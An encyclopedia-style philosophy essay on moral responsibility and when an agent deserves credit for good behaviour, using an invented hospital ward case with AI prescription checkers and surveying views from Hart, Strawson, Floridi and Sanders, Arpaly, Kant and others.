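# Moral responsibility and the judgement that an agent behaved well, in people, artificial agents and teams

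## The meanings of responsibility

Moral responsibility is the relation people have to their own conduct when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what a person must know, control or be free to do before others may blame them. The judgement that someone behaved well and deserves credit for it seems to depend on the same relation.

In an invented case, a doctor on a hospital ward prescribes ten times the right dose of a drug. Two AI agents, programs that check prescriptions without step-by-step human direction, each flag the order. A nurse withholds the dose, and the patient is unharmed. The flags were correct, and the nurse did what a nurse should do. Calling a flag correct only compares it with a standard, as one might check a thermometer, but giving the nurse credit also treats the good result as in some way her doing. Who on the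 ward, if anyone, behaved well in the sense that earns credit depends on what "responsible" means, and people use that word for several different things.

### One word, several senses

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher of law, illustrated the different meanings of responsibility in 1968 with a story about a drunken ship's captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He always said that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.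 Hart sorted these uses into four kinds: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility, the last with a legal and a moral branch. Other classifications are longer, such as the one in Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, which has six kinds.

A storm can be responsible for a wreck only in the causal sense, which applies to weather and animals as readily as to people. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to AI systems and ask only whether something was a cause, not whether it was the main one. They suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the ward example, suppose one flag would have been enough to stop the nurse. The patient would still have been safe if just one flag had been missing, so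 neither flag counts as a cause if we ask only whether the result would have happened anyway. But one flag and an attentive nurse form a sufficient set, and the flag is necessary within that set. On this test, both flags and the nurse helped to save the patient.

The captain's responsibility for his passengers' safety came from his role. Hart used "role" loosely, so two friends on a climbing trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps have each taken on a responsibility. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, but hardly a responsibility, and Hart guessed that the word suits duties that are fairly complex and need attention over time. Such duties often extend to results as well as effort. Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that a captain has to get the ship and everyone on it safely to their destination,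 and that trying is not enough. The doctor and the nurse have such duties towards the patient. The AI agents have a task, but Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can have legal or moral duties. AI systems cannot have legal duties because no legal system recognises them as legal persons. They cannot have moral duties because, on this view, a moral agent must be able to choose not to act as it does, and AI systems cannot.

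Legal liability and moral blame overlap but often differ. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, gives the example of laws against selling adulterated milk. Under strict liability, a seller who took proper care and didn't know anything was wrong with the milk is still guilty. Many other offences serve some economic scheme, such as a state monopoly of transport, and may fall outside ordinary morality. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, finds it almost undeniable that in English private law a person can owe compensation without being morally culpable. Conversely, in the ward example, there may be nothing to compensate if no one was injured, but the doctor may still deserve blame.

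When the doctors judged the captain responsible for his actions, they meant that he had capacity-responsibility, the mental abilities that make someone a candidate for praise and blame. These include understanding, reasoning and self-control. Normal adults have them, and most people think that very young children and other animals do not. Much recent theory describes the central ability as reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act on them.

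People can easily confuse having the capacity for responsibility with deserving the compliment "a responsible person". The captain had the capacity but did not deserve the compliment. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, describes the opposite case, in which adults praise consistently well-behaved young children as responsible before the children have the capacity. Hart explained the compliment through role-responsibility, as a disposition to take one's duties seriously. Boxer thinks the compliment belongs in a separate category, partly because it and role-responsibility have different opposites. A parent who does not deserve the compliment is irresponsible, whereas a passer-by with no duty to the child is not responsible for the child.

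That leaves moral responsibility for a particular act. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines that he knocks over an expensive vase at a friend's party and the friend angrily asks who is responsible. The friend can see that somebody knocked it over, and wants to know whose fault it was. If Tognazzini did it on purpose, a court might hold him legally responsible and make him pay. The other guests might resent or rebuke him, and so treat him as morally responsible. If he had simply stumbled, he would have been just as much the cause, but their resentment would have been hard to defend.

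### Being responsible and holding responsible

Suppose the ward manager thanks the nurse and reprimands the doctor. She is holding them responsible, meaning that she responds to them in ways that make sense if they are morally responsible for what they did. Whether they are responsible is a separate question, because a manager can reprimand the wrong person and a good deed can go unnoticed.

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) based his account of responsibility on people's responses to one another, above all gratitude and resentment, which he called reactive attitudes. According to Tognazzini, most philosophers now think that Strawson conflated being responsible with being the object of these attitudes. They usually correct this by saying that responsible people are those towards whom such attitudes would be appropriate, whether or not anyone has them.

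A judgement about an act also differs from a judgement about the person who did it. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, notes that people sometimes call a person responsible for something and mean only that she brought it about, without judging whether it was good or bad. More often, the speaker is evaluating both the act and the person.

Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, separated whether an act was bad from whether the agent was responsible for it by looking at how people defend themselves. Suppose you dropped the tea-tray. You might say that an emotional storm was about to break out and the crash prevented it. This is a justification, because you accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. Or you might say that there was a wasp. This is an excuse, because you admit that dropping the tray was bad but deny that you were fully responsible. The doctor's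 prescription would be justified if this patient had built up a tolerance and needed the larger dose. If the hospital's records showed another patient's weight, the prescription was wrong, but the doctor may not be to blame.

Similarly, an agent can do the right thing without deserving credit for it. If the nurse had withheld the dose only because she confused this patient with one who was going home that afternoon, withholding it would still have been right, but nobody would give her credit for catching the error.

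### When responsibility fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most theories share. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have known, or been able to consider, what her action might lead to, and she must have acted freely.

A person does not control a muscle spasm. If a guest's arm jerks and knocks a vase off its shelf, the movement breaks the vase, but the guest does not direct that movement.

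Someone who flips a switch and, with no reason to expect it, sets off an explosion lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires. But ignorance excuses only when it is blameless, which makes the doctor's case difficult. He presumably did not know that he had written ten times the right dose, but he may be to blame for not knowing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, quotes Hart's remark that people are blamed "a hundred times a day" for inattention and for not stopping to think. Hart generally saw nothing wrong with this, but he made an exception for people whose mental or physical condition meant that they could not have done what they failed to do. That exception would not cover a doctor who skipped a check because he was in a hurry, though it might cover one who was falling ill and did not realise it.

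A real case resembles the ward example. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that the machine produced many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had got used to ignoring them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose, even though a warning was in front of her. Her ignorance does not seem entirely innocent, but much of the fault surely lies with whoever built a machine that showed so many irrelevant messages that operators learned to ignore them.

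A bank clerk who opens the safe because a robber is aiming a pistol at her knows what she is doing and controls her hands, but she does not act freely, and few would blame her. Pressure does not excuse everything, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* explains that Aristotle thought sailors who throw cargo overboard to save their ship in a storm do not act fully voluntarily and should not be blamed, but he rejected the idea that any threat could "compel" a man to kill his mother. How much pressure it takes to excuse an act seems to depend partly on what people can reasonably expect of one another, so the freedom condition is not a purely psychological test.

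In each of these cases the person has an excuse, which removes blame for one act without changing the person's general standing. An exemption means that the agent is not someone others can blame at all. Strawson distinguished the two by sorting what people say in mitigation. Suppose a man treads on your hand in a crowded train. "He was pushed" is an excuse. It makes resentment over your hand inappropriate, but you could still resent him tomorrow for something else. If a two-year-old treads on your hand, "he's only a child" is an exemption, and resentment is inappropriate whatever he meant by it. Strawson also noted that some pleas suspend the ordinary attitudes for a time, such as "he wasn't himself" for someone under great strain.

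The doctor at the end of a double shift would want an excuse rather than an exemption, because an exemption would imply that he was unfit to prescribe. He would probably also lose credit for the many prescriptions he got right if he were exempted, since most philosophers assume that praise and blame require the same capacities.

### The threat from determinism

All of this supposes that people sometimes control what they do. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future, human choices included. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets it out, holds that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither of these is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists, who hold that responsibility can survive determinism,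 answer that being caused to act is different from being compelled to. A person whose choices have causes can still do as she chooses, and would have acted differently had she chosen differently. Critics reply that someone under an overwhelming compulsion would also have acted differently had he chosen to, but was unable to make that choice. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered an example of someone who seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Jones does something for his own reasons, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers, but never has to step in. Opponents dispute whether the example closes off every alternative without assuming determinism from the start. The problem would remain even if determinism were false, because a choice that came about by chance is no more under a person's control than one with a cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia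 of Philosophy, most philosophers now side with the compatibilists but do not agree on where the argument against them goes wrong.

### Why blame gets more attention than praise

Philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise. One reason is that blame can bring sanctions, so it seems more pressing to say when people deserve it. Misplaced blame is unfair and unpleasant, while misplaced praise does not usually hurt the person who receives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains its own emphasis on blame mainly by blame's closer connection with freedom, responsibility and desert. People praise buildings, paintings and loyal dogs, none of which they could blame, so praise alone is little evidence that its object is a responsible agent. English usage also links responsibility more closely with blame. A person can be "to blame" for something but not "to praise" for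 it, and talk of "holding someone responsible" usually means that something has gone wrong.

There are reasons to doubt that praise is simply the opposite of blame, which makes the neglect of praise matter more. Minimally decent behaviour does not seem to earn praise, even though minor wrongs can earn blame. The nurse would quickly have been blamed if she had given the dose despite two flags. By withholding it, she may have done no more than her job requires, and it is not obvious how much credit she deserves.

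Praise and blame may also require different kinds of freedom. Susan Wolf, whose view Williams discusses, argues that someone who cannot appreciate the reasons for acting well is not responsible for acting badly, but that someone so firmly committed to acting well that she could not steal or betray is still praiseworthy. Williams leaves the question open, though he finds it odd to think that an ability to do the right thing should count for less because it is totally reliable. If Wolf is right, an inability to do otherwise might excuse the doctor, but a nurse who could never have brought herself to give that dose would deserve no less praise.

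## Calling behaviour good and giving the agent credit

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian philosopher, distinguished two senses of "praise" in *Free Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). Alm (2007), in *On an Apparent Asymmetry in Attitude Desert*, explains that praise in the weaker sense is just a favourable grade. For example, praising an apple for being crisp means saying it does well on a scale that matters for apples. In the stronger sense, praise is "the opposite of blame", though Alm adds that Smart did not explain what that means.

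Smart used "dispraise" for an unfavourable grade, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he took blame to be dispraise plus an ascription of responsibility. A greengrocer can dispraise a bruised apple but cannot blame it. Similarly, strong praise would be a favourable grade plus an ascription of responsibility. Smart's idea of responsibility was thin, because he thought praise and blame were tools for influencing conduct, but his distinction is useful even to people who reject that theory.

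Telech (2022), in *Praise*, draws nearly the same distinction. Praising a mountain or a sunset is roughly evaluating it positively, whereas praising a person for an action gives her credit for it and so treats her as a responsible agent. The words alone often don't make clear which is meant. "She did well to withhold that dose" could compare a nurse's conduct with the ward's protocol in a staff appraisal, or give her credit when said by the patient's daughter.

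### From credit to responsibility

The stronger sense of praise suggests an argument that good behaviour, in the full moral sense, requires a responsible agent:

1. To judge behaviour morally good in the full sense is to credit the agent with it.
2. Only a responsible agent can deserve credit.
3. So behaviour is good in the full sense only if the agent is responsible for it.

"Credit" here has to mean judging that credit is due, not giving it. In Telech's main example, Alicia spends hours helping Bader with his asylum application. Satan could recognise that she did the right thing for the right reasons, and so judge that she deserves praise, yet think her a sucker and not praise her. Warm feelings are not necessary either. Stout, in *On the Significance of Praise*, imagines a boxer who gets up from the mat and tells a rival he hates, through gritted teeth, that it was an exceptional punch.

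If credit means credit that is due, the conclusion follows from the premises. But the words "in the full sense" could make the first premise true by definition, and then the argument would show nothing about behaviour that people call good without thinking about credit. The interesting question is whether behaviour can be morally good, and not just efficient or useful, when nobody deserves credit for it.

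### A machine, a dog, a child and an adult

Suppose a dispensing machine has counted tablets for ten years without an error. It deserves a high rating, and the hospital would be sensible to buy another. If it began to miscount, someone should put a notice on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that it is useful for everyone to know that a machine is faulty or a mug is cracked, but that neither object is blameworthy. The tablet counter likewise gets no credit, and "the machine behaved well" seems to mean only that it worked.

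A rescue dog that digs a skier out of an avalanche is harder to classify. The skier may feel lasting gratitude, which Strawson considers a response to good will. But the dog showed him no good will if it was playing a game that its trainers had taught it to enjoy. Another dog might stay beside an injured owner because it is attached to her. Nobody could reasonably demand this of a dog, or blame one that wandered off, but the attachment is the dog's own and explains what it did, so it seems wrong to treat this dog like the tablet counter. Anyone who wants to give it a little credit must either deny that credit requires responsibility or accept that there is a simple form of responsibility that a dog can have.

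Praise for small children raises a more direct doubt about the second premise. Stout argues that a young child who shares her toys without prompting deserves praise, although an adult who did something equally simple would not. He thinks the praise is appropriate precisely because the child lacks moral capacity. If he is right, some agents deserve credit because they are not yet fully responsible.

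When parents praise a child for sharing a toy, they are surely in part encouraging her to do it again. But encouragement does not explain why it matters that nobody prompted her, or why she would deserve less praise if she had given the toy away because she was bored with it. Stout suggests that people praise children for simple kindness because they do not expect children to recognise the moral reasons for it. That is plausible, but a child who shares because her friend looks left out has recognised a reason, or something close to one. She is praised for using that ability, and praised more because it is unusual at her age. Stout also thinks that autistic people, who may need considerable effort to work out what others want, can deserve praise for acts that would earn other people none. But he says that they can make sound moral judgements, so they too are praised for using an ability they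 have. Difficulty can therefore add to credit, and an agent may deserve some credit before it is fully open to blame, but neither example shows that an agent with no relevant ability could deserve any.

With an adult, the problem is instead with the first premise. Stout imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for drinks, feels tired after work, and goes anyway because he promised. He does the right thing for the right reason, but he hardly deserves moral praise. This can't be because praise is only for going beyond duty. Someone who wades into a pond to save a drowning boy does only what she ought to do, yet the boy's family could still heap praise on her. If keeping the promise was good behaviour but earned him no credit, then judging behaviour good is not the same as crediting the agent.

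A defender of the argument can reply that some credit is too small to mention. Suppose Stout had forgotten the promise and happened to walk into the same bar. His friend would be just as pleased to see him, but would be wrong to think better of him for turning up. Stout himself quotes Adam Smith's remark that a man who applauds us for motives that had no influence on our conduct "applauds not us, but another person". The difference between the cases suggests that Stout deserved some credit for keeping the promise, even though nobody would congratulate him on it.

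### Good behaviour without a responsible agent

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the first premise. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count a system as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. They call the second ability autonomy, though many moral philosophers mean much more by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on computing draws a similar contrast between autonomy in computer science, which tends to mean carrying out complex tasks without human help, and autonomy in moral philosophy, which can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motivations.

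Floridi and Sanders then define moral goodness by a threshold. An observer chooses which features of the system to look at, and the threshold sets limits on them. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For a prescription checker, the threshold might require it to flag every order above a certain dose for the patient's weight. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the checker has intentions or any other mental states.

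This is a moral standard because the limit exists to protect patients. But it is crude, since a single missed order would make the checker evil, and few people would call a nurse evil for missing one error in twenty years. The people who set the limit also decide what it should protect, and if they set it badly, patients could come to harm even if the checker never crossed it.

Floridi and Sanders distinguish being the source of a morally good or bad action from being responsible for it, and they do not claim that such agents are responsible. They call the source "accountable", which is confusing because most writers on responsibility reserve that word for something more demanding. One of their examples is search-and-rescue dogs, which are the source of something good when they save lives. But to the dogs it is a game, and they are not morally responsible for it.

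James Moor's *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) also gives a way to rank machines without assuming they are responsible. Moor's ethical-impact agents have effects that matter morally, like the robot jockeys that replaced boys in camel races in Qatar. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and reason with them. Full ethical agents can also justify their judgements, as an ordinary adult can, and Moor associates them with consciousness, intentions and free will.

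Only a full ethical agent seems to be a candidate for credit. The checkers on the ward are probably implicit agents if their designers wrote in the dose limits, and they might be explicit agents if they weighed the danger of an overdose against the patient's need for pain relief. An explicit agent can handle cases its designers did not foresee. This is a good reason to prefer it, but it does not mean the agent deserves more praise in Smart's stronger sense.

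Deborah Johnson objects to calling any such system a moral agent. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) she agrees that computer systems matter morally, because they are part of what people do to one another. But she argues that a moral agent acts on intentions that arise from its own freedom, and that computer systems have no such intentions. Their purposes come from the people who design and use them. When a checker flags an order, the pharmacists who chose the dose limits and the hospital that installed the program are also acting, and we may overlook them if we treat the checker as a moral agent. The Stanford entry gives the comparable case of content-moderation software, whose design reflects what developers, managers and clients think users should be able to read.

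Floridi and Sanders could answer that they have already said the source of an action need not be responsible for it, so people can still hold the designers responsible. They could add that sometimes no designer is at fault. If a system has changed its own rules since it was installed, people who insist on finding a human culprit may blame someone who could not have foreseen the result. It would be better to identify the system as the source of the harm and modify it or switch it off.

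This reply answers the logical part of Johnson's objection but not her practical worry. An accident report that named the software as the source of an overdose could be correct in Floridi and Sanders's sense and still make it easier for the manufacturer to avoid questions. Perhaps it is safest to keep their standard but drop the word "agent". We could then say that the flags were morally good because they protected a patient, and leave open whether there was anyone to credit for them. This would show that "morally good" can be used without giving credit, but not that this use captures everything people mean when they say that the nurse behaved well.

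### Which kind of responsibility credit requires

The second premise also depends on what "responsible" means. Gary Watson distinguished two faces of responsibility in 1996, in reply to Susan Wolf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wolf criticised theories on which a person is responsible for whatever comes from her "real self", meaning that her will governs her conduct and her values govern her will. These theories explain why someone under hypnosis is not responsible. But a traumatic childhood can shape a person's values, and Wolf thought that tracing a bad act to such values was a superficial kind of judgement. She argued that to deserve praise or blame, a person must also be able to form her values in the light of what is true and good.

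Watson denied that the judgement was superficial. Conduct that comes from a person's values can show what she cares about, and that is central to how people assess one another. He called this responsibility as attributability. He agreed with Wolf that responsibility also involves accountability, his term for the way people make demands on one another and react negatively to those who fail to meet them. Such reactions can hurt, so they raise questions of fairness that do not come up when we ask only what an act shows about someone. A man raised in terrible conditions may have acted cruelly, and his cruelty may reflect his own values, but it might still be unfair to hold him to a standard he had so little chance to learn to respect.

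David Shoemaker, in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), separates a third sense, answerability. On his account, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement about reasons, and accountability her regard for other people. A mother may remain devoted to a son who has robbed her, though she can think of no reason why she should. Her devotion is part of her character, but asking her to defend it would be misplaced. In the nurse's case, all three kinds of response make sense. The patient can admire the nurse's conscientiousness, a colleague can ask why she distrusted the order, and the ward manager can demand that she take such warnings seriously.

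Watson gives a reason to think that credit requires less than blame. He suggests, in a passage that Stout quotes, that blame requires that a person could have avoided the wrong, because it is unfair to impose sanctions that people had no reasonable chance to avoid. Praise is not a sanction, so this requirement does not apply to it. If accountability has stricter conditions than attributability only because blame can do harm, credit may require only attributability.

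Stout replies that undeserved praise can hurt too. An academic who has become famous through plagiarism may find each new compliment painful because it reminds him that he is being praised for someone else's work. But the problem is that the work is not his. He had every opportunity to do otherwise, and learning this would not help him. The example makes attributability look more important to praise, but gives little support to the requirement that the agent could have avoided what he did.

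Admiration for talent supports the same conclusion. Alm compares Einstein with a hack scientist who made just as much effort and differed only in inborn ability. Neither man controlled how much ability he had, but Einstein seems to deserve more admiration. Disdain for a lack of ability seems different. In the film *Taxi Driver*, a young cabbie tells an older one that his rambling advice is about the dumbest thing he has ever heard, and the older man asks whether he was expecting Bertrand Russell. The reply is fair, because the older man could not have done as well as Russell however hard he tried.

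Alm attributes the difference to what criticism implies. There is usually no point in criticising someone who cannot do better, so people who are criticised take it to mean that they could have done better with reasonable effort. The cabbie resents that suggestion, which may be false even if his advice was stupid. On this view, a lack of control is a reason not to express disdain but does not by itself make the disdain undeserved. This gives the case for attributability only limited support, because admiring someone's physics is not the same as giving him moral credit.

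Wolf's side can also raise a difficulty. Suppose a nurse was brought up to follow every written rule and would have followed a harmful one just as faithfully. She withholds an order with two flags because the ward's rules say to. Her act expresses her values, but it is not obvious that she deserves credit for protecting the patient, since concern for the patient plays little part in her decision. If credit requires only attributability, the values that matter must at least include some concern for what made the act right. The small child who noticed her friend's face would then have a better claim to credit than this nurse, even though the nurse is fully accountable and the child is not.

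### The two checkers

If calling behaviour good only means rating it, both AI checkers behaved well. Each flagged an order it should have flagged, and we can say so without knowing how they work. Floridi and Sanders would also call the checkers morally good, provided they have never let a similar order through. Someone who accepts the three-step argument would say that these judgements are true of the flags, but that they don't amount to saying the checkers behaved well in the full sense.

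A checker could deserve credit that depends on accountability only if others could make moral demands on it. A hospital can return a program that does not meet its specification, but this is closer to rejecting faulty goods than to reproaching a colleague. Answerability requires the checker to judge something to be a reason. A checker can display a message that the dose is ten times the maximum for the patient's weight, which is a good reason to withhold the drug. But a programmer could attach the same message to any flag, whatever had triggered it, so the message alone does not show that the checker made such a judgement.

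Attributability is less certain. If a checker compares each order with a fixed limit, the concern for patients belongs to whoever chose the limit. Instead of using a fixed limit, a second checker might look through the patient's records and repeat its warning in different ways when the doctor dismisses it. The two flags would get the same rating, but the second checker would have the better claim to credit only if its persistence expressed something it valued, as the faithful dog's seems to.

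## Doing the right thing for the right reason

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing but hardly deserves moral credit for it. Kant said such acts lack moral worth. Philosophers now generally use "moral worth" to mean the value a right act has when its rightness is not an accident and the agent deserves credit for it.

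The shopkeeper sets fair prices on purpose, but one reason to call them an accident is that his motive could easily have led him to cheat. *Kant on Moral Worth* gives the example of a shopkeeper who treats her customers fairly until she has cornered the market.

But the shopkeeper would deserve no more credit if his motive were more reliable. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always leads to right action, so customers never have to worry. She compares the shopkeeper to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. That reader has picked a great novel, but not because it is great. Similarly, the shopkeeper did not choose his prices because they were fair.

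### Kant's condition and its rivals

For Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, that is, because morality requires it. Someone who helps a neighbour purely out of compassion does not meet this condition. Kant thought such motives deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Arpaly, in *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, takes him to mean that people should encourage compassion because it often leads to right acts, not that those acts have moral worth.

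Compassion can lead people to help with wrongdoing. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, repeat an example from the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, in which someone helps a person carry a heavy painting, and the person turns out to be an art thief. A helper who cared about doing the right thing would at least have had a reason to ask whose painting it was.

Arpaly rejects Kant's condition. In her view, a person is praiseworthy for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not she thinks of them as moral reasons. If a price is right because it treats customers fairly, the shopkeeper must set it for that reason to deserve praise. Arpaly adds that, other things being equal, a person deserves more praise the more strongly she cares about what makes the act right.

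Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar condition, that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. She argues that combining this condition with utilitarianism has implausible implications, which she counts against utilitarianism. The problem may be that if acts are right only because they maximise overall happiness, someone who pulls a boy out of a pond for the boy's sake is not acting for quite the right reason.

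Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, stays closer to Kant. She thinks an act has moral worth if and only if the agent is motivated by both a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that this act is right. Zoë Johnson King instead thinks an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does the right thing deliberately. As Tal and Tierney explain, the agent has to be trying to do what she believes is right, but her belief does not have to amount to knowledge.

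Michael Smith, another moral philosopher, thought that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. He said that someone who cares only about doing what she believes is right has "a fetish or moral vice". A patient might well be dismayed to learn that the nurse had no interest in him and was only doing her duty. But a nurse can meet any of the Kantian conditions and still care about her patient, although under those conditions her caring is not what gives her act its moral worth.

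### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is stealing, so he thinks he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to do it. But when the chance comes, he can't. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well give up trying to be good.

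Huck does the right thing, but whether he deserves credit depends partly on what stopped him from turning Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was just too soft-hearted to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that if Huck was merely squeamish, he did good by accident. But she suggests that during their time on the raft, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever putting this into words. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men as less than human. If this is why he can't turn Jim in, he is responding to what makes turning Jim in wrong, even though he doesn't know that it is wrong.

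This Huck deserves credit on Arpaly's and Markovits's conditions but not on the Kantian ones, because he isn't acting from duty, doesn't know that helping Jim is right, and isn't trying to do what is right. Fabian Lorentzon, speaking at Stockholm University's *Higher seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2024), suggested that Huck's moral beliefs are partly correct. Huck believes, for instance, that people should be loyal to their friends. But he also believes that Miss Watson's property rights outweigh this, so he thinks that helping Jim is wrong on balance.

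Johnson King argues that strong concern for what matters morally makes a person's character more praiseworthy, but does not make the person more praiseworthy for acting rightly. Huck could then be a good boy who deserves no credit for not turning Jim in. This is hard to accept, because his concern for Jim is what stopped him. A Kantian might answer that loyalty could also have led Huck to hide a friend who had committed a murder. That is a fair point about loyalty, but it is weaker against the respect for Jim as a person that Arpaly describes.

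### Being right by luck

The shopkeeper has the wrong motive, but someone with a good motive can also do the right thing by luck, if her belief about what is right is true only by chance. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, describes two people who each text a rabbi with a moral question. One gets her answer from the rabbi, who is wise. The other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and is right only by chance. Both have true beliefs and good grounds for them, but only the first has knowledge. Philosophers call examples like the second "Gettier cases", after Edmund Gettier, who used them to show that a justified true belief may not be knowledge.

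If both people do as the message says, Sliwa's condition gives moral worth only to the first person's act. Sinhababu thinks that both acts have the same moral worth, and concludes that moral worth can't require knowledge. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that such cases don't convincingly show this. One point in Sliwa's favour is that the second person would have followed the thief's advice even if it had been terrible. But both people took the same trouble to find out what was right, and neither could have noticed any difference between the messages. It seems unfair to give the second person less credit because of a theft she knew nothing about.

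Johnson King's condition treats the two alike, since both are trying to do what they believe is right. Arpaly's condition also treats them alike, but it might give neither of them credit. If the message says what to do but not why, a person who follows it may not know what makes the act right, and so can't be doing it for that reason. This seems too strict if she asked the question because she was afraid of hurting someone, since she was already responding to a moral reason, even though she needed help to see what to do.

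### The sincere fanatic

People can also be sincerely devoted to duty and badly wrong about what it is. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron, who believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not wrong to kill people in general. He would very much like to kill Tamara, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Leaving her alone is right, so he seems to deserve credit under Johnson King's condition, at least as stated. Arpaly denies that he deserves credit, because Tamara's being Jewish has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

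Sliwa could agree with Arpaly about this case. Ron correctly believes he should spare Tamara, but he inferred this from a false and repulsive principle, so he arguably doesn't know it. The knowledge requirement gives a good result here, though its result about the stolen phone is doubtful.

A fanatic's wrong act has no moral worth on any of these accounts, because only right acts can have it, but his sincerity might still excuse him from blame. Adolf Eichmann, who organised mass killing for the Nazis, seems to have sincerely thought that his acts were defensible, and he defended them with a twisted version of Kant's ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant could condemn such a man because, in Kant's view, anyone who wanted to could see that such acts are wrong. But people's moral understanding varies a great deal with their upbringing. Arpaly's example is Kant himself,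 who believed that masturbation was a grave wrong, most likely because everyone around him believed it and he never heard anyone question it.

Arpaly argues that if people can make honest mistakes about morality, we can't both credit Huck and say that acting from duty gives an act moral worth. She starts with ignorance of ordinary facts. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison. If acting from duty is what gives right acts their moral worth, it can't also be what drives someone to a blameworthy act, so a Nazi who honestly believes that killing is his duty must be excused. But if a false moral belief can remove blame in the way that Eve's false belief about the pills does, it should also be able to remove credit, and Huck would deserve none because he believes that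 he is doing wrong. If Huck does deserve credit, his false moral belief has not removed it, and the honest Nazi's false moral belief does not remove his blame.

Tal and Tierney think that both kinds of motive can matter. They approach the question through wrong acts, partly because people's intuitions about blame may be better developed than their intuitions about praise, as Susan Wolf suggested. A wrongdoer may be moved by what makes his act wrong, such as the pain it causes, or by the wrongness itself. Tal and Tierney argue that each kind of motive can affect how much blame he deserves, and that praise for right acts probably works the same way.

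One could defend this view against Arpaly by denying that moral ignorance works like ignorance of facts. If Eve thinks the pills are poison, she can't be giving them to Sasha for the sake of his health. But Huck can think that he is stealing and still respond to Jim as a person. So Eve's mistake might remove credit while Huck's does not. This defence would give Huck credit without giving up on duty, but it would still excuse the honest Nazi, which many people will find unacceptable.

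### Three reasons for withholding the dose

If the nurse on the ward withholds the dose only because she fears a reprimand, she is in the same position as the shopkeeper, and none of these philosophers would give her moral credit. The hospital still has good reason to reprimand careless staff, since fear of a reprimand may protect patients.

If she withholds the dose to protect the patient, Arpaly and Markovits would give her credit for that alone. Kant, Sliwa and Johnson King would also ask whether she was moved by the thought that it was right. Most real nurses would presumably know that it was right and care about that too, so these philosophers would rarely disagree in practice. They would disagree if she had been taught that a nurse must never overrule a doctor, but withheld the dose because she couldn't bear to hurt the patient and felt guilty afterwards, much as Huck does.

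The nurse who acts because of a rule is the hardest of the three to judge, because people follow rules for different reasons. If she follows this one because she knows that dose limits keep patients safe, she is acting for the patient's sake. But she might instead think it is her duty to follow the ward's rules. Johnson King would then give her credit, and Sliwa could too if a trustworthy rule is enough for the nurse to know that withholding the dose is right. Arpaly would probably give her little or no credit, because a massive overdose would be wrong even without a rule against it.

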